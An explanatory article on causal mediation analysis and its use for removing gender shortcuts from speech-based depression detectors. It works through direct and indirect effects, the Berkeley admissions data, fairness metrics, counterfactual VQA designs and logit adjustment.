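# Removing direct demographic shortcuts from classifiers by subtracting the direct effect

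## Demographic shortcuts and the language of direct and indirect effects

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels to new cases, such as "depressed" or "not depressed" to a recorded interview. When the cases are people, the data often include a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender, race or age on which the decision should not improperly depend. If a label is more common in one group than in another, the classifier can learn a demographic shortcut, a rule that predicts the label from the attribute instead of from the relevant evidence. One remedy, developed for programs that answer questions about images and later applied to demographic attributes, treats the shortcut as a direct causal effect of the attribute on the prediction. The method estimates that effect, subtracts it from the classifier's score and uses the remaining score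 to make the decision. Its terms come from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that splits a cause's effect into parts that act through different pathways.

Depression detection from speech gives a simple example. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on recordings from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews conducted by a virtual agent, with diagnoses based on a standard questionnaire. In their training set, 24 of the 63 women (38%) and 19 of the 79 men (24%) were depressed. Because these shares, called base rates, differ between the two groups, gender alone carries some information about the label.

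A detector can gain accuracy by using gender. Suppose it can tell from most voices whether the speaker is depressed, but 40% of depressed people and 20% of people without depression have ambiguous voices, with the same rates for men and women. By Bayes' rule, an ambiguous voice doubles the odds of depression. A woman with such a voice starts from odds of 24 to 39 and ends with a 55% chance of being depressed, while a man starts from 19 to 60 and ends at 39%. The most accurate rule therefore classifies the ambiguous women as depressed and the ambiguous men as not depressed, and it is right for 89.2% of all 142 people. The most accurate rule that ignores gender classifies every ambiguous speaker as not depressed and is right for 87.9%.

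That extra point of accuracy harms people in both groups. The detector diagnoses depression in about eight women who are not depressed, but not in men with the same voices. It also misses about eight depressed men whom it would have flagged if they were women. The gain also depends on the base rates staying the same. In a clinic where 30% of women and 30% of men were depressed, an ambiguous voice would mean a 46% chance of depression for either, so a detector that still flagged women with ambiguous voices would be wrong about them more often than right.

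Hu and colleagues describe the same two harms, over-diagnosis of women and poorer recognition of depression in men. The studies they cite for this concern medical diagnosis and self-report in human patients, not software. Their own experiment is more relevant. Before any correction, one of their two detectors classified women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, although depression was about equally common among the women and men in the test group.

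### The causal graph and its counterfactuals

In a causal graph, points represent variables and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The smallest graph relevant here has three points. An attribute X affects an outcome Y directly, through the arrow X → Y, and indirectly, through the chain X → M → Y. M, the mediator, carries the indirect part of the effect.

In Hu and colleagues' graph of their detector, gender and the acoustic cues of the voice both feed into a fused feature, which feeds into the diagnosis. Gender may have a proper role on this route, since a pitch that is low for a woman can be ordinary for a man. A second arrow runs directly from gender to the diagnosis, bypassing the voice, and Hu and colleagues treat only this arrow as bias.

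To separate the two routes one needs a notation in which the attribute can take two values at once. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, the work on questions about images from which Hu and colleagues took their method, write the outcome as a function of attribute and mediator together. In that notation:

- Y(x, m) is the value of the outcome when the attribute is x and the mediator is m.
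- M(x) is the value that the mediator takes when the attribute is x.
- x* is a reference value of the attribute, against which one measures change.

Y(x, M(x)) is the outcome when the attribute is x and the mediator responds to it normally. Y(x, M(x*)) is an unusual but useful case, the outcome when the attribute is x but the mediator takes the value it would have if the attribute were x*. The literature calls this combination counterfactual because no one ever observes it in a single person.

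In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001) imagines a drug that causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, which may also affect how well the drug works. If x means taking the drug, x* means not taking it, M is the amount of aspirin taken, and Y is recovery, then Y(x, M(x*)) is the recovery of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

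### Five effects

Each effect in this literature is a difference between two such states. The total effect (TE) compares the two ordinary states, so the attribute changes from x* to x and the mediator responds. The natural direct effect (NDE) changes the attribute but keeps the mediator at the value it would have had at the reference x*. Subtracting the NDE from the TE leaves the total indirect effect (TIE), which Niu and colleagues use as the debiased score.

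The total effect (TE) also splits into the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the total direct effect. The NIE is the change in the output when only the mediator changes and the direct input stays at its reference value. The total direct effect is the TE minus the NIE, which is the change from switching the attribute's direct input when the mediator is already at its new value.

We can calculate all five quantities in a toy model where Y = X + 2M + 3XM, M = X, and X changes from 0 to 1. The four combinations of X and M give Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 6.

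| Effect | Formula | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total direct effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The total effect of 6 is 1 + 5 under the first split and 4 + 2 under the second. The two natural effects add up to only 3. The remaining 3 is the coefficient on the product XM, which is included in the indirect effect under the first split and in the direct effect under the second.

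This holds generally. Subtracting the NIE from the TIE gives

[Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))] − [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))].

The first bracket is the effect of the mediator's change on the outcome when the attribute is x, and the second is the effect of the same change when the attribute is x*. The brackets differ only if the mediator's effect differs between the two values of the attribute, which statisticians call an interaction. Without the term 3XM in the toy model, the two brackets are equal. The TE is then 3, the NDE and the total direct effect are both 1, and the TIE and the NIE are both 2.

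The choice affects what remains in a detector's score. Suppose a flat, slow voice raises the depression score more for women than for men. That excess is an interaction between gender and voice, so it belongs to the TIE, and subtracting the NDE leaves it in the score.

In Pearl's slightly different form of the relation, the total effect of going from x* to x equals the NIE of that change minus the NDE of the reverse change, from x back to x*. In the toy model the reverse NDE is 2 − 6 = −4, so the total effect is 2 − (−4) = 6, as before. The total direct effect is therefore the natural direct effect of the reverse change with the opposite sign. In a linear model, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the effect, so the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects.

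One way to avoid counterfactuals is to fix the mediator at a constant m and then change the attribute. Pearl calls the resulting effect the controlled direct effect. In the toy model it equals 1 + 3m, which is 1 when m = 0 and 4 when m = 1, so someone has to choose m. It also has no indirect counterpart, because there is no variable one could hold constant to block the direct arrow.

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ completely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the extra aspirin. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at a working dose, equals the total effect. If aspirin alone also does nothing for this patient, the NIE is zero too, even though the total effect is not. The TIE equals the total effect,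 because all of it would vanish if the patient did not take the aspirin. Loosely, the TIE measures how much of the effect depends on the mediator, and the NIE measures how much the mediator produces by itself.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined these concepts in 1992, before they were used in machine learning. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, a typical question was how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland called this quantity the "pure direct effect" and also defined the total indirect effect. In 2001, Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect, renamed it the "natural" direct effect, expressed it using causal graphs, and worked out conditions for estimating it from data.

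Pearl also tied it to discrimination law. A United States appeals court held in 1996 that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. Pearl reads this as a natural direct effect. With men as the reference group, the NDE of sex on hiring is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as if they were women's. The NIE is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications. If nothing else reveals applicants' sex, a rule that hides it from the employer removes the direct path but not the indirect one.

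### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

The standard illustration of the two paths comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12,763 people applied to 101 departments in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined in 1975 whether the university was discriminating by sex. Within departments, most of the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Statisticians call this kind of disappearance or reversal Simpson's paradox.

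In causal terms, sex is the attribute, choice of department the mediator and admission the outcome. The six largest departments show the pattern well.

| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
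| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Across these six departments combined, the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. But when Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighted the departments the same way for both sexes, the average admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women.

Their average uses the mix of all applicants, so it is not quite any of the five effects. For the natural direct effect Pearl proposed a thought experiment in which every woman keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the form. If nothing else links the choice of department to the chance of admission, the effect is a weighted sum:

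NDE = sum over departments of (men's rate − women's rate) × (share of women who applied there).

Combining each sex's admission rates with each sex's choice of departments gives all four states at once.

| | Departments women chose | Departments men chose |
|---|---|---|
| Women's admission rates | 30.3% | 51.5% |
| Men's admission rates | 30.3% | 44.5% |

The total effect of going from woman to man is 44.5 − 30.3, or about 14 points. The NDE is the difference between the two entries in the left-hand column, which is practically zero, so women would have gained almost nothing, on average, by applying as men. The TIE is therefore the whole 14 points.

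The result is different if we start from the men. If they had applied to the same departments but written "female", their admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.5%, a natural direct effect of 7 points in women's favour. Both results are correct. They differ because sex and department interact, mainly in department A, which admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men. Department A drew 825 men but only 108 women, so it has much more weight in an average over men's choices than in an average over women's.

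Because the NDE is an average, a value near zero does not establish that every department treated the sexes alike. Bhadane and colleagues point out that an NDE can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. Something similar happens here, where the large advantage for women in department A offsets small advantages for men in C and E, although those small differences may be due to chance.

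The same gap in admission rates can arise because a committee favors men or because men and women apply to different departments, and the causal graph separates these two paths. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simple model in which X = 1 for men and D = 1 for science departments. The probability of choosing science is 0.5 + λX, and the probability of admission is 0.1 + αX + βD. The gap between men and women is then α + λβ, where α is the direct effect and λβ is the effect through the department. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points and entirely indirect. If α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is also 14 points, but it comes entirely from the committee's preference for men.

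Arithmetic can separate the direct and indirect paths, but deciding which of them is objectionable requires a value judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim consider it clearly unacceptable to base a decision directly on gender, but arguably acceptable to base it on department choice. Bickel and colleagues were less comfortable with the indirect path. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their conclusion that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and argues that the outcome can be unfair even if no committee was biased.

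The statistician William Kruskal raised a more technical objection, which Bhadane and colleagues take up. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if some unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a plausible example: women who applied to engineering in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men who did, in which case equal admission rates would conceal discrimination.

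### Measures of fairness

Most evaluations of classifiers count decisions and errors in each group rather than measuring causal effects. Four of these counts recur in tests of the subtraction method. A "positive" prediction assigns the label, such as a diagnosis of depression.

The disparate impact ratio is the rate of positive predictions in one group divided by the rate in another. A value of 1 means that the detector flags both groups equally often. Hu and colleagues put women in the numerator, so a value above 1 means that it flags women more often. The accuracy gap, which they call Equal Accuracy, is the absolute difference between the share of correct predictions among women and the share among men, and its ideal value is 0.

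Two further measures separate the kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of people without the label whom the classifier nevertheless flags:

false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).

A classifier's true positive rate is the share of people with the label whom it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of people without the label whom it flags. Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion listed in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), requires only equal true positive rates.

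These measures can give very different results for the same detector. One example is the earlier rule that labels women with ambiguous voices depressed and men with ambiguous voices not depressed, assuming it makes no mistakes on clear voices.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as depressed | 50.5% | 14.4% |
| Accuracy | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 60% |

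The detector has a disparate impact ratio of 3.5 and fails equalized odds on both true positive and false positive rates. Its accuracy gap is under three points, which makes it look nearly fair, because accuracy gives false alarms and missed cases the same weight. Here all the false alarms are among women and all the missed cases are among men.

The disparate impact ratio has the opposite weakness. A detector that diagnosed everyone in the training set correctly would have no accuracy gap and would satisfy equalized odds. But it would flag 38% of the women and 24% of the men, a ratio of 1.58, and could only lower that ratio to 1 by misdiagnosing some people.

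## How a neural classifier is built to subtract the direct effect

To subtract a direct effect, a classifier has to produce two scores for each person, one based on all its usual inputs and one based on the protected attribute alone. An ordinary neural network produces only the first, because its layers mix the inputs together. Hu and colleagues therefore split their depression detector into two branches, one for each path in their causal graph: the direct path from gender to the diagnosis and the path through the fused feature. The branches' outputs are combined only in a final formula, where it is easy to switch one of them off.

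### The two branches

The attribute-only branch is a small network whose only input is the speaker's gender. It produces two logits, or unnormalized scores, one for "depressed" and one for "not depressed". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Gender takes only two values in these data, so this branch can learn only two pairs of logits, one for women and one for men. If it learned only from its own errors, it would end up predicting the rates of depression in the training set, 38% for women and 24% for men. For example, logits of −0.6 for "depressed" and 0.6 for "not depressed" give a 23% chance of depression, close to the rate among the men.

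The fused branch is a complete depression detector, and Hu and colleagues also test it alone to see how biased it is without correction. They built two versions. The first converts the recording into spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and cuts them into short overlapping clips. A network condenses the clips into 64 numbers that describe the whole recording. Gender is added as a 65th number, and a small classifier turns all 65 into two logits. The second version cuts the interview at each question instead of at fixed lengths and describes the recording with 256 numbers before adding gender in the same way.

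### The fusion function and the reference constant

Call the gender branch's logit for a class *a* and the fused branch's logit for the same class *b*. The fusion function combines them into a single score:

h(a, b) = log σ(a + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is always negative and approaches 0 as the sum grows. Without the sigmoid and logarithm, the formula would be a + b. The gender branch would then cancel out of the later subtraction, and there would be no reason to keep it after training.

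The other score requires the gender branch to work normally while the fused branch receives no input. But a neural network cannot accept an empty input. A silent recording would still count as input, and a zero for gender might be the code for one of the genders. The method therefore leaves the fused branch out of the calculation and replaces its output with a learned number, the reference constant ε, which is the same for every recording.

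Niu and colleagues, who introduced this device for questions about images, also use one constant for all possible answers. They reason that someone with no information would be equally likely to guess any answer. When they let the network learn a separate constant for each answer, accuracy on their main benchmark fell by half.

The reference state here is therefore different from the one in the Berkeley example, which compared women with men. This method compares a gender that the detector knows with one that it does not. If a* is the gender branch's output when gender is withheld, the effects from the causal theory become:

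- TE = h(a, b) − h(a*, ε)
- NDE = h(a, ε) − h(a*, ε)
- TIE = TE − NDE = h(a, b) − h(a, ε)

The term with a* appears in both the total effect and the natural direct effect, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The method therefore doesn't require specifying what the gender branch would output without a gender.

### Training

Training adjusts the two branches with a classification loss and the constant with a separate divergence loss. The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Hu and colleagues apply it to two outputs, the gender branch's logits and the combined score h(a, b), and add the results.

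The fused branch has no loss of its own and is trained only through the combined score, to which the gender branch already contributes. If the gender branch has captured the difference in base rates, learning it again in the fused branch does little to reduce the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore expect the gender branch to capture the gender bias and the fused branch to capture the evidence of illness.

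The divergence loss compares two probability distributions over the labels. Let p be the softmax of the combined scores h(a, b), and p′ the softmax of the scores h(a, ε). The loss for one recording is the average over the two classes of

−p × log p′.

Training with this loss changes only ε. Hu and colleagues call the loss a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula is actually another cross-entropy, but it differs from the divergence only by a term that does not depend on ε, so minimizing either gives the same ε.

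With a single constant for both classes, ε controls how strongly p′ reflects the gender branch. With the earlier logits of −0.6 and 0.6, a man's chance of depression under p′ is 50% if ε is 5, as if his gender carried no information. The chance is 35% if ε is 0, and 23% if ε is −5, the same as the gender branch's own prediction. Niu and colleagues wanted p′ to be about as concentrated on one class as p, because otherwise either the total effect or the direct effect would dominate the difference.

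Because ε is learned, nobody has to choose it by trial and error on held-out data. Hu and colleagues say their method needs no such tuning, so they merged the development set, normally reserved for tuning, into the training set. That claim may be too optimistic. Suppose training goes well, so that the gender branch predicts each gender's base rate and the combined model's probabilities average out to the same rates. The divergence loss is then lowest when p′ also matches the base rates, but p′ only approaches them as ε falls toward minus infinity. There would be no best finite value, and the final ε would depend on the learning rate and on when training stopped. In practice, the balance could settle elsewhere, since the loss on the combined score also changes the gender branch. Still, choosing how long to train may amount to tuning ε.

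### Two evaluations and one subtraction

In the procedure, g is gender, v is the voice recording, d is the correct diagnosis, and eps is the reference constant.

```
TRAINING, for each batch of (g, v, d):
    a  = gender_branch(g)            # one logit per class
    b  = fused_branch(g, v)          # one logit per class
    s  = log_sigmoid(a + b)          # all inputs present
    s0 = log_sigmoid(a + eps)        # fused branch replaced

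    update gender_branch and fused_branch to reduce
        cross_entropy(softmax(a), d) + cross_entropy(softmax(s), d)
    update eps alone to reduce
        mean over classes of  -softmax(s) * log(softmax(s0))

PREDICTION, for one recording (g, v):
    a   = gender_branch(g)
    b   = fused_branch(g, v)
    TIE = log_sigmoid(a + b) - log_sigmoid(a + eps)
    return the class with the larger TIE
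```

Made-up numbers for one man show the prediction step. His voice gives some sign of depression, and ε is 0.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender branch, a | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fused branch, b | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| First evaluation, log σ(a + b) | −0.744 | −0.513 |
| Second evaluation, log σ(a + ε) | −1.037 | −0.437 |
| Difference (TIE) | 0.293 | −0.076 |

The combined score favors "not depressed", but after the subtraction the larger score is for "depressed".

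The second evaluation adds almost no computation because it only applies the fusion function again to logits that the gender branch has already produced. The model processes the audio, which is the slow part, only once. After training, the second evaluation has only two possible results, one for women and one for men, and each is a pair of numbers. A clinic could store these four numbers and subtract the right pair each time.

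### From questions about images to gender

The design comes from visual question answering, in which a program receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer. Such programs often learn to answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, "yellow" is usually the right answer to a question about a banana's color. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that on one widely used dataset, a model that never received the images still answered about 44% of the questions correctly. In these programs, the question plays the same role as gender does in the depression detector.

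RUBi adds a branch that receives only the question and trains it alongside the main model. For each answer, the branch produces a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score during training. In an example from Cadene and colleagues, the question branch favors "yellow" as the color of a banana. When the image shows a yellow banana, this lowers the main model's loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from the image. When the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more. After training, Cadene and colleagues delete the question branch and use the main model alone.

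Niu and colleagues objected that deleting the question branch loses legitimate context, because a question that starts with "what color" should rule out every answer that is not a color. They therefore kept the branch at test time and subtracted its direct effect. In causal terms, they showed that RUBi already decides by the natural indirect effect (NIE), and they replaced it with the total indirect effect (TIE). For RUBi, the change takes a few lines of code and one new constant. RUBi ranks answers by the main model's score z, while the modified version ranks them by (z − c) × σ(q), where c is the constant and q is the question branch's score. The factor σ(q) keeps the question's influence on which answers are plausible.

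Their full design has a third branch, which receives only the image. The fusion function adds all three logits before taking log σ, and in the second evaluation the constant replaces both the image branch and the main model. They also tested a simpler graph without the direct path from image to answer, and the published version of their paper describes the image branch as optional. Hu and colleagues use this two-branch form, with no branch that receives only the voice.

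The same reduced design had already appeared in work on recognizing emotions in photographs, where the shortcut is the background. In the training data, for example, seaside scenes mostly show happy people. In *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) train one branch on images with the person blacked out and combine it with an existing emotion recognizer through log σ(a + b). They also use a constant that is the same for every image. Their training differs in that they apply the classification loss to h(a, ε), the score they later subtract, while Hu and colleagues apply it to the shortcut branch's logits alone.

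| Design | Input to the shortcut branch | Input to the main branch | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadene and colleagues | Question | Question and image | Delete the shortcut branch |
| Niu and colleagues | Question | Question and image | Subtract its direct effect |
| Yang and colleagues | Background | Person and background | Subtract its direct effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Gender | Gender and voice | Subtract its direct effect |

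Replacing the question with gender makes the network much simpler. Niu and colleagues' classifier handles countless possible questions and 3,000 answers, while the depression detector handles two genders and two labels. A question also needs an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, and the question branch shares this encoder with the main model. Cadene and colleagues had to stop the question branch's own loss from changing the encoder, or the main model would have learned the shortcut they wanted to isolate. The toxic-language detector in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs the same precaution, though it uses a different fusion function and allows its constants to be set by hand. Gender is a single number that needs no encoder, so the depression detector avoids this problem.

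The case for keeping the shortcut variable is weaker for gender than for the question in visual question answering. A program can't answer a question it hasn't received, but a depression detector can run on voice alone. Including gender as an input makes sense only if it helps the detector interpret the voice, as in the earlier example of pitch.

### What the method needs in use

Both evaluations contain the gender branch's output, and the fused branch also takes gender as an input. The detector therefore needs each speaker's gender at prediction time as well as during training. A clinic that does not record gender, or is not allowed to use it, cannot run the detector as designed. The clinic could guess gender from the voice, but a wrong guess would make the detector subtract the wrong pair of numbers. The design also has no defined input for someone who is neither of the two genders in the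 training data.

A more basic limitation is that the fused branch may still carry gender. Hu and colleagues separate direct and indirect effects by the network's wiring, so whatever passes through the fused branch counts as indirect, even if the 65th number alone produced it. Training does not penalize the fused branch for using gender on its own. The loss on the combined score also cannot determine which branch should hold that information, because raising the gender branch's logits for men and lowering the fused branch's logits for men by the same amount would leave every combined score unchanged.

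The gender branch's own loss constrains it by pulling it toward the base rates, which are all that a branch with two possible inputs can learn. Suppose the depressed women in the training set had, by chance, sat farther from the microphone than the other speakers. The fused branch could learn that a faint recording means depression if the speaker is a woman. This gender-specific error would have no medical basis, and it would remain in the TIE.

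Removing the 65th number would not solve the problem, because voices themselves reveal a great deal about the speaker. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) examines depression detectors built on networks pretrained on speech, in tests where the same people appear in the training and test data. One detector identified the speaker 91% of the time and classified depression correctly 98% of the time. Another type, which could barely tell speakers apart, classified depression correctly only 62% to 67% of the time. After training meant to remove identity, the first detector still identified the speaker 67% of the time and classified depression correctly 95% of the time. These systems differ from Hu and colleagues', and the study measured identity rather than gender, but features that can single out one speaker very probably contain information about the speaker's gender too.

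*Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) reports a sex difference in other speech-based detectors, with three fine-tuned models all detecting depression better in women than in men. The gap could come from a shortcut in the voice features or from real differences in how depression sounds in women and men, and a gender-only branch cannot separate the two.

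The subtraction also corrects only for shortcuts that have a branch. In *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) criticize Niu and colleagues' method for correcting for the question but not the image. They report that it sometimes names a prominent object in the image when the question calls for a number or a yes or no. Similarly, a detector with only a gender branch does not correct for age or accent. Each of those attributes would have to be recorded and given its own branch, and someone would have to suspect the shortcut first.

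## What the subtraction does to the score

In a detector with two labels, subtracting the direct effect amounts to moving the cut-off for a diagnosis. An ordinary detector diagnoses depression in anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. After the subtraction, women and men have different cut-offs, and the reference constant ε controls how far each one is from 50%. This follows from Hu and colleagues' formulas with a little algebra, though they do not describe their method this way.

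### From a subtraction to a cut-off

The result depends on the fusion function. With a plain sum of the logits, the gender branch would cancel out, and subtracting the direct effect would give the same diagnoses as deleting that branch after training.

With the fusion function log σ(a + b), the gender branch no longer cancels. To keep the algebra short, let its logits be u for "depressed" and −u for "not depressed", and let the fused branch's logits be v and −v. The detector diagnoses depression when the total indirect effect (TIE) for "depressed" is the larger one, that is, when the difference D between the two TIEs is positive:

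D = [log σ(u + v) − log σ(u + ε)] − [log σ(−u − v) − log σ(−u + ε)].

Because log σ(x) − log σ(−x) = x, the two terms that contain v reduce to u + v. Writing log σ(x) as −log(1 + e^(−x)) in the other two gives

D = u + v − log[(1 + e^(u − ε)) / (1 + e^(−u − ε))].

The logarithm at the end is the correction. When ε is large and positive, both exponentials approach zero, and so does the correction. At ε = 0, the fraction equals e^u, so the correction is u. When ε is large and negative, the exponentials are much larger than the 1s, so the fraction approaches e^(2u) and the correction approaches 2u.

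Suppose the gender branch has learned the base rates in Hu and colleagues' training set, 24 of 63 women and 19 of 79 men. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The softmax of u and −u has log-odds of 2u, so u is half the log-odds of each base rate, −0.24 for women and −0.57 for men. The table compares a woman and a man for whom the fused branch gives the same output, v = 0.3.

| Reference constant ε | Score D | Woman | Man |
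|---|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | u + v | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| 0 | v | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Large and negative | v − u | 0.54 | 0.87 |

Without a correction, the detector diagnoses only the woman. At ε = 0 it treats the two alike, and at the other extreme the man has the higher score.

We can also express the rule in probabilities. Let p be the probability of depression from the first evaluation, which uses all the inputs, and p′ the probability from the second, in which ε replaces the fused branch. D is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of p′, so it is positive exactly when p is greater than p′. This holds even if the logits are not symmetric. Since p′ depends only on the person's gender and on ε, it acts as a cut-off for that gender. In the previous section's made-up example, the man's p was 44% and his p′ was 35%, so the detector classified him as depressed even though p was below 50%.

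| Reference constant ε | Cut-off for women | Cut-off for men |
|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 46% |
| 0 | 44% | 36% |
| −2 | 39% | 27% |
| Large and negative | 38% | 24% |

However training sets ε, the cut-off stays between 50% and the gender branch's own estimate.

### Where training moves the cut-offs

Suppose the gender branch has learned the base rates and the combined model is calibrated for each gender, so that among women it gives a 40% chance of depression, 40% are depressed, and the same holds for men and for every other probability. The divergence loss then keeps lowering ε, as explained in the previous section, and p′ approaches the base rates. The detector therefore approaches a rule that flags anyone whose probability of depression exceeds the base rate for their gender, which is 38% for women and 24% for men.

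By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of depression given gender and voice equal the log-odds of the gender's base rate plus the log of a likelihood ratio. That ratio compares how common such a voice is among depressed and non-depressed people of the same gender. A probability above the base-rate cut-off means a ratio above 1, so the rule flags everyone whose voice is even weak evidence of depression.

In the first section's example, ambiguous voices had a ratio of 2 for both genders, so the rule flags all ambiguous speakers, women at 55% and men at 39%. It catches every depressed person and wrongly flags 20% of the others in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. It produces about 20 false alarms, compared with 8 for the detector that used the shortcut, while missed cases fall from 8 to none. Accuracy drops from 89.2% to 86.1%. The outcome also depends on how far training has gone, because the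 ambiguous men fall below their cut-off if ε stays above about 0.43.

When the branches are calibrated, v − u subtracts the right amount, even though it reverses the sign of the gender branch's logit. This is because the logits are scaled differently in the two classification losses. The gender branch's own probability has log-odds of 2u, but the combined probability has log-odds of u + v, so the gender branch contributes only half of the base rate's log-odds to the combined score. For the combined probability to be calibrated, the fused branch has to supply the other half, which it can do because gender is one of its inputs. Then v equals u plus the log of the likelihood ratio, and v − u is the log of the likelihood ratio alone.

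So a fully trained fused branch would carry half of the shortcut, and that half would remain in the score v. If the fused branch has not learned its half, v − u does overcorrect. The woman and the man with v = 0.3 would then have equally suspicious voices, but the man would have a higher v − u. After correction, Hu and colleagues' detectors did flag men more often than women.

### Prior correction under another name

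Subtracting the log-odds of a base rate is an old statistical technique called prior correction, and machine-learning researchers call a general form of it logit adjustment. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) applied it to image collections in which some classes are much rarer than others. The method subtracts τ log P(y) from the logit of each class y, where P(y) is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength. If the model's probabilities are accurate and τ is 1, the adjusted classifier minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. Menon and colleagues note that the version with τ = 1 was already standard, and cite work from 2001.

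Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, extended the idea to shortcuts, such as the background in a set of bird photographs where waterbirds mostly appear against water. They prove that subtracting the logarithm of P(y, a), the share of the data with label y and attribute a, maximizes the average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute. For a woman in the depression data, the corrections for the two labels differ by log(24/39), the log-odds of the women's base rate. Hu and colleagues' detector subtracts the same amount when ε is large and negative.

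A clinic could therefore reach the same limiting rule by subtracting one number for women and another for men from the score of an ordinary detector that takes gender as an input. The clinic would not need a gender branch, a reference constant or a second evaluation, and it might not even need to record gender at prediction time. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts the combination of label and attribute, subtracts the log of each combination's share, and adds up the results for each label.

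Hu and colleagues have no explicit setting for the strength of the correction, but the reference constant ε determines it, as τ does for Menon and colleagues. When u is small, the correction is close to 2u / (1 + e^ε), so the equivalent τ is about 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.12 at ε = 2, 0.5 at ε = 0 and 0.88 at ε = −2. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by checking calibration on held-out data. *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (2020), another causal method for rare classes, multiplies the term it subtracts by an explicit factor α.

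#### The overall base rate

The full correction removes more than the difference between women and men. It also removes the fact that depression is less common than its absence in both groups. A derivation by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, separates the two. If the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent once the label is known, then

P(label | everything) ∝ P(label | other evidence) × P(label | shortcut) / P(label).

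Dividing by the last fraction removes only the shortcut and leaves the overall base rate in place. Clark and colleagues ignored P(label) in practice, because the classes were equally common in some of their datasets, and for visual questions they wanted to remove the overall frequencies anyway.

In the depression data, 43 of 142 people (30%) across both genders were depressed. Keeping that rate gives cut-offs of 59% for women and 42% for men, instead of 38% and 24%, and no ambiguous speaker is then diagnosed. In this example, women and men with equally suspicious voices get the same diagnosis under either pair of cut-offs. Choosing between the pairs depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid a missed case, which is a medical judgement unrelated to gender bias.

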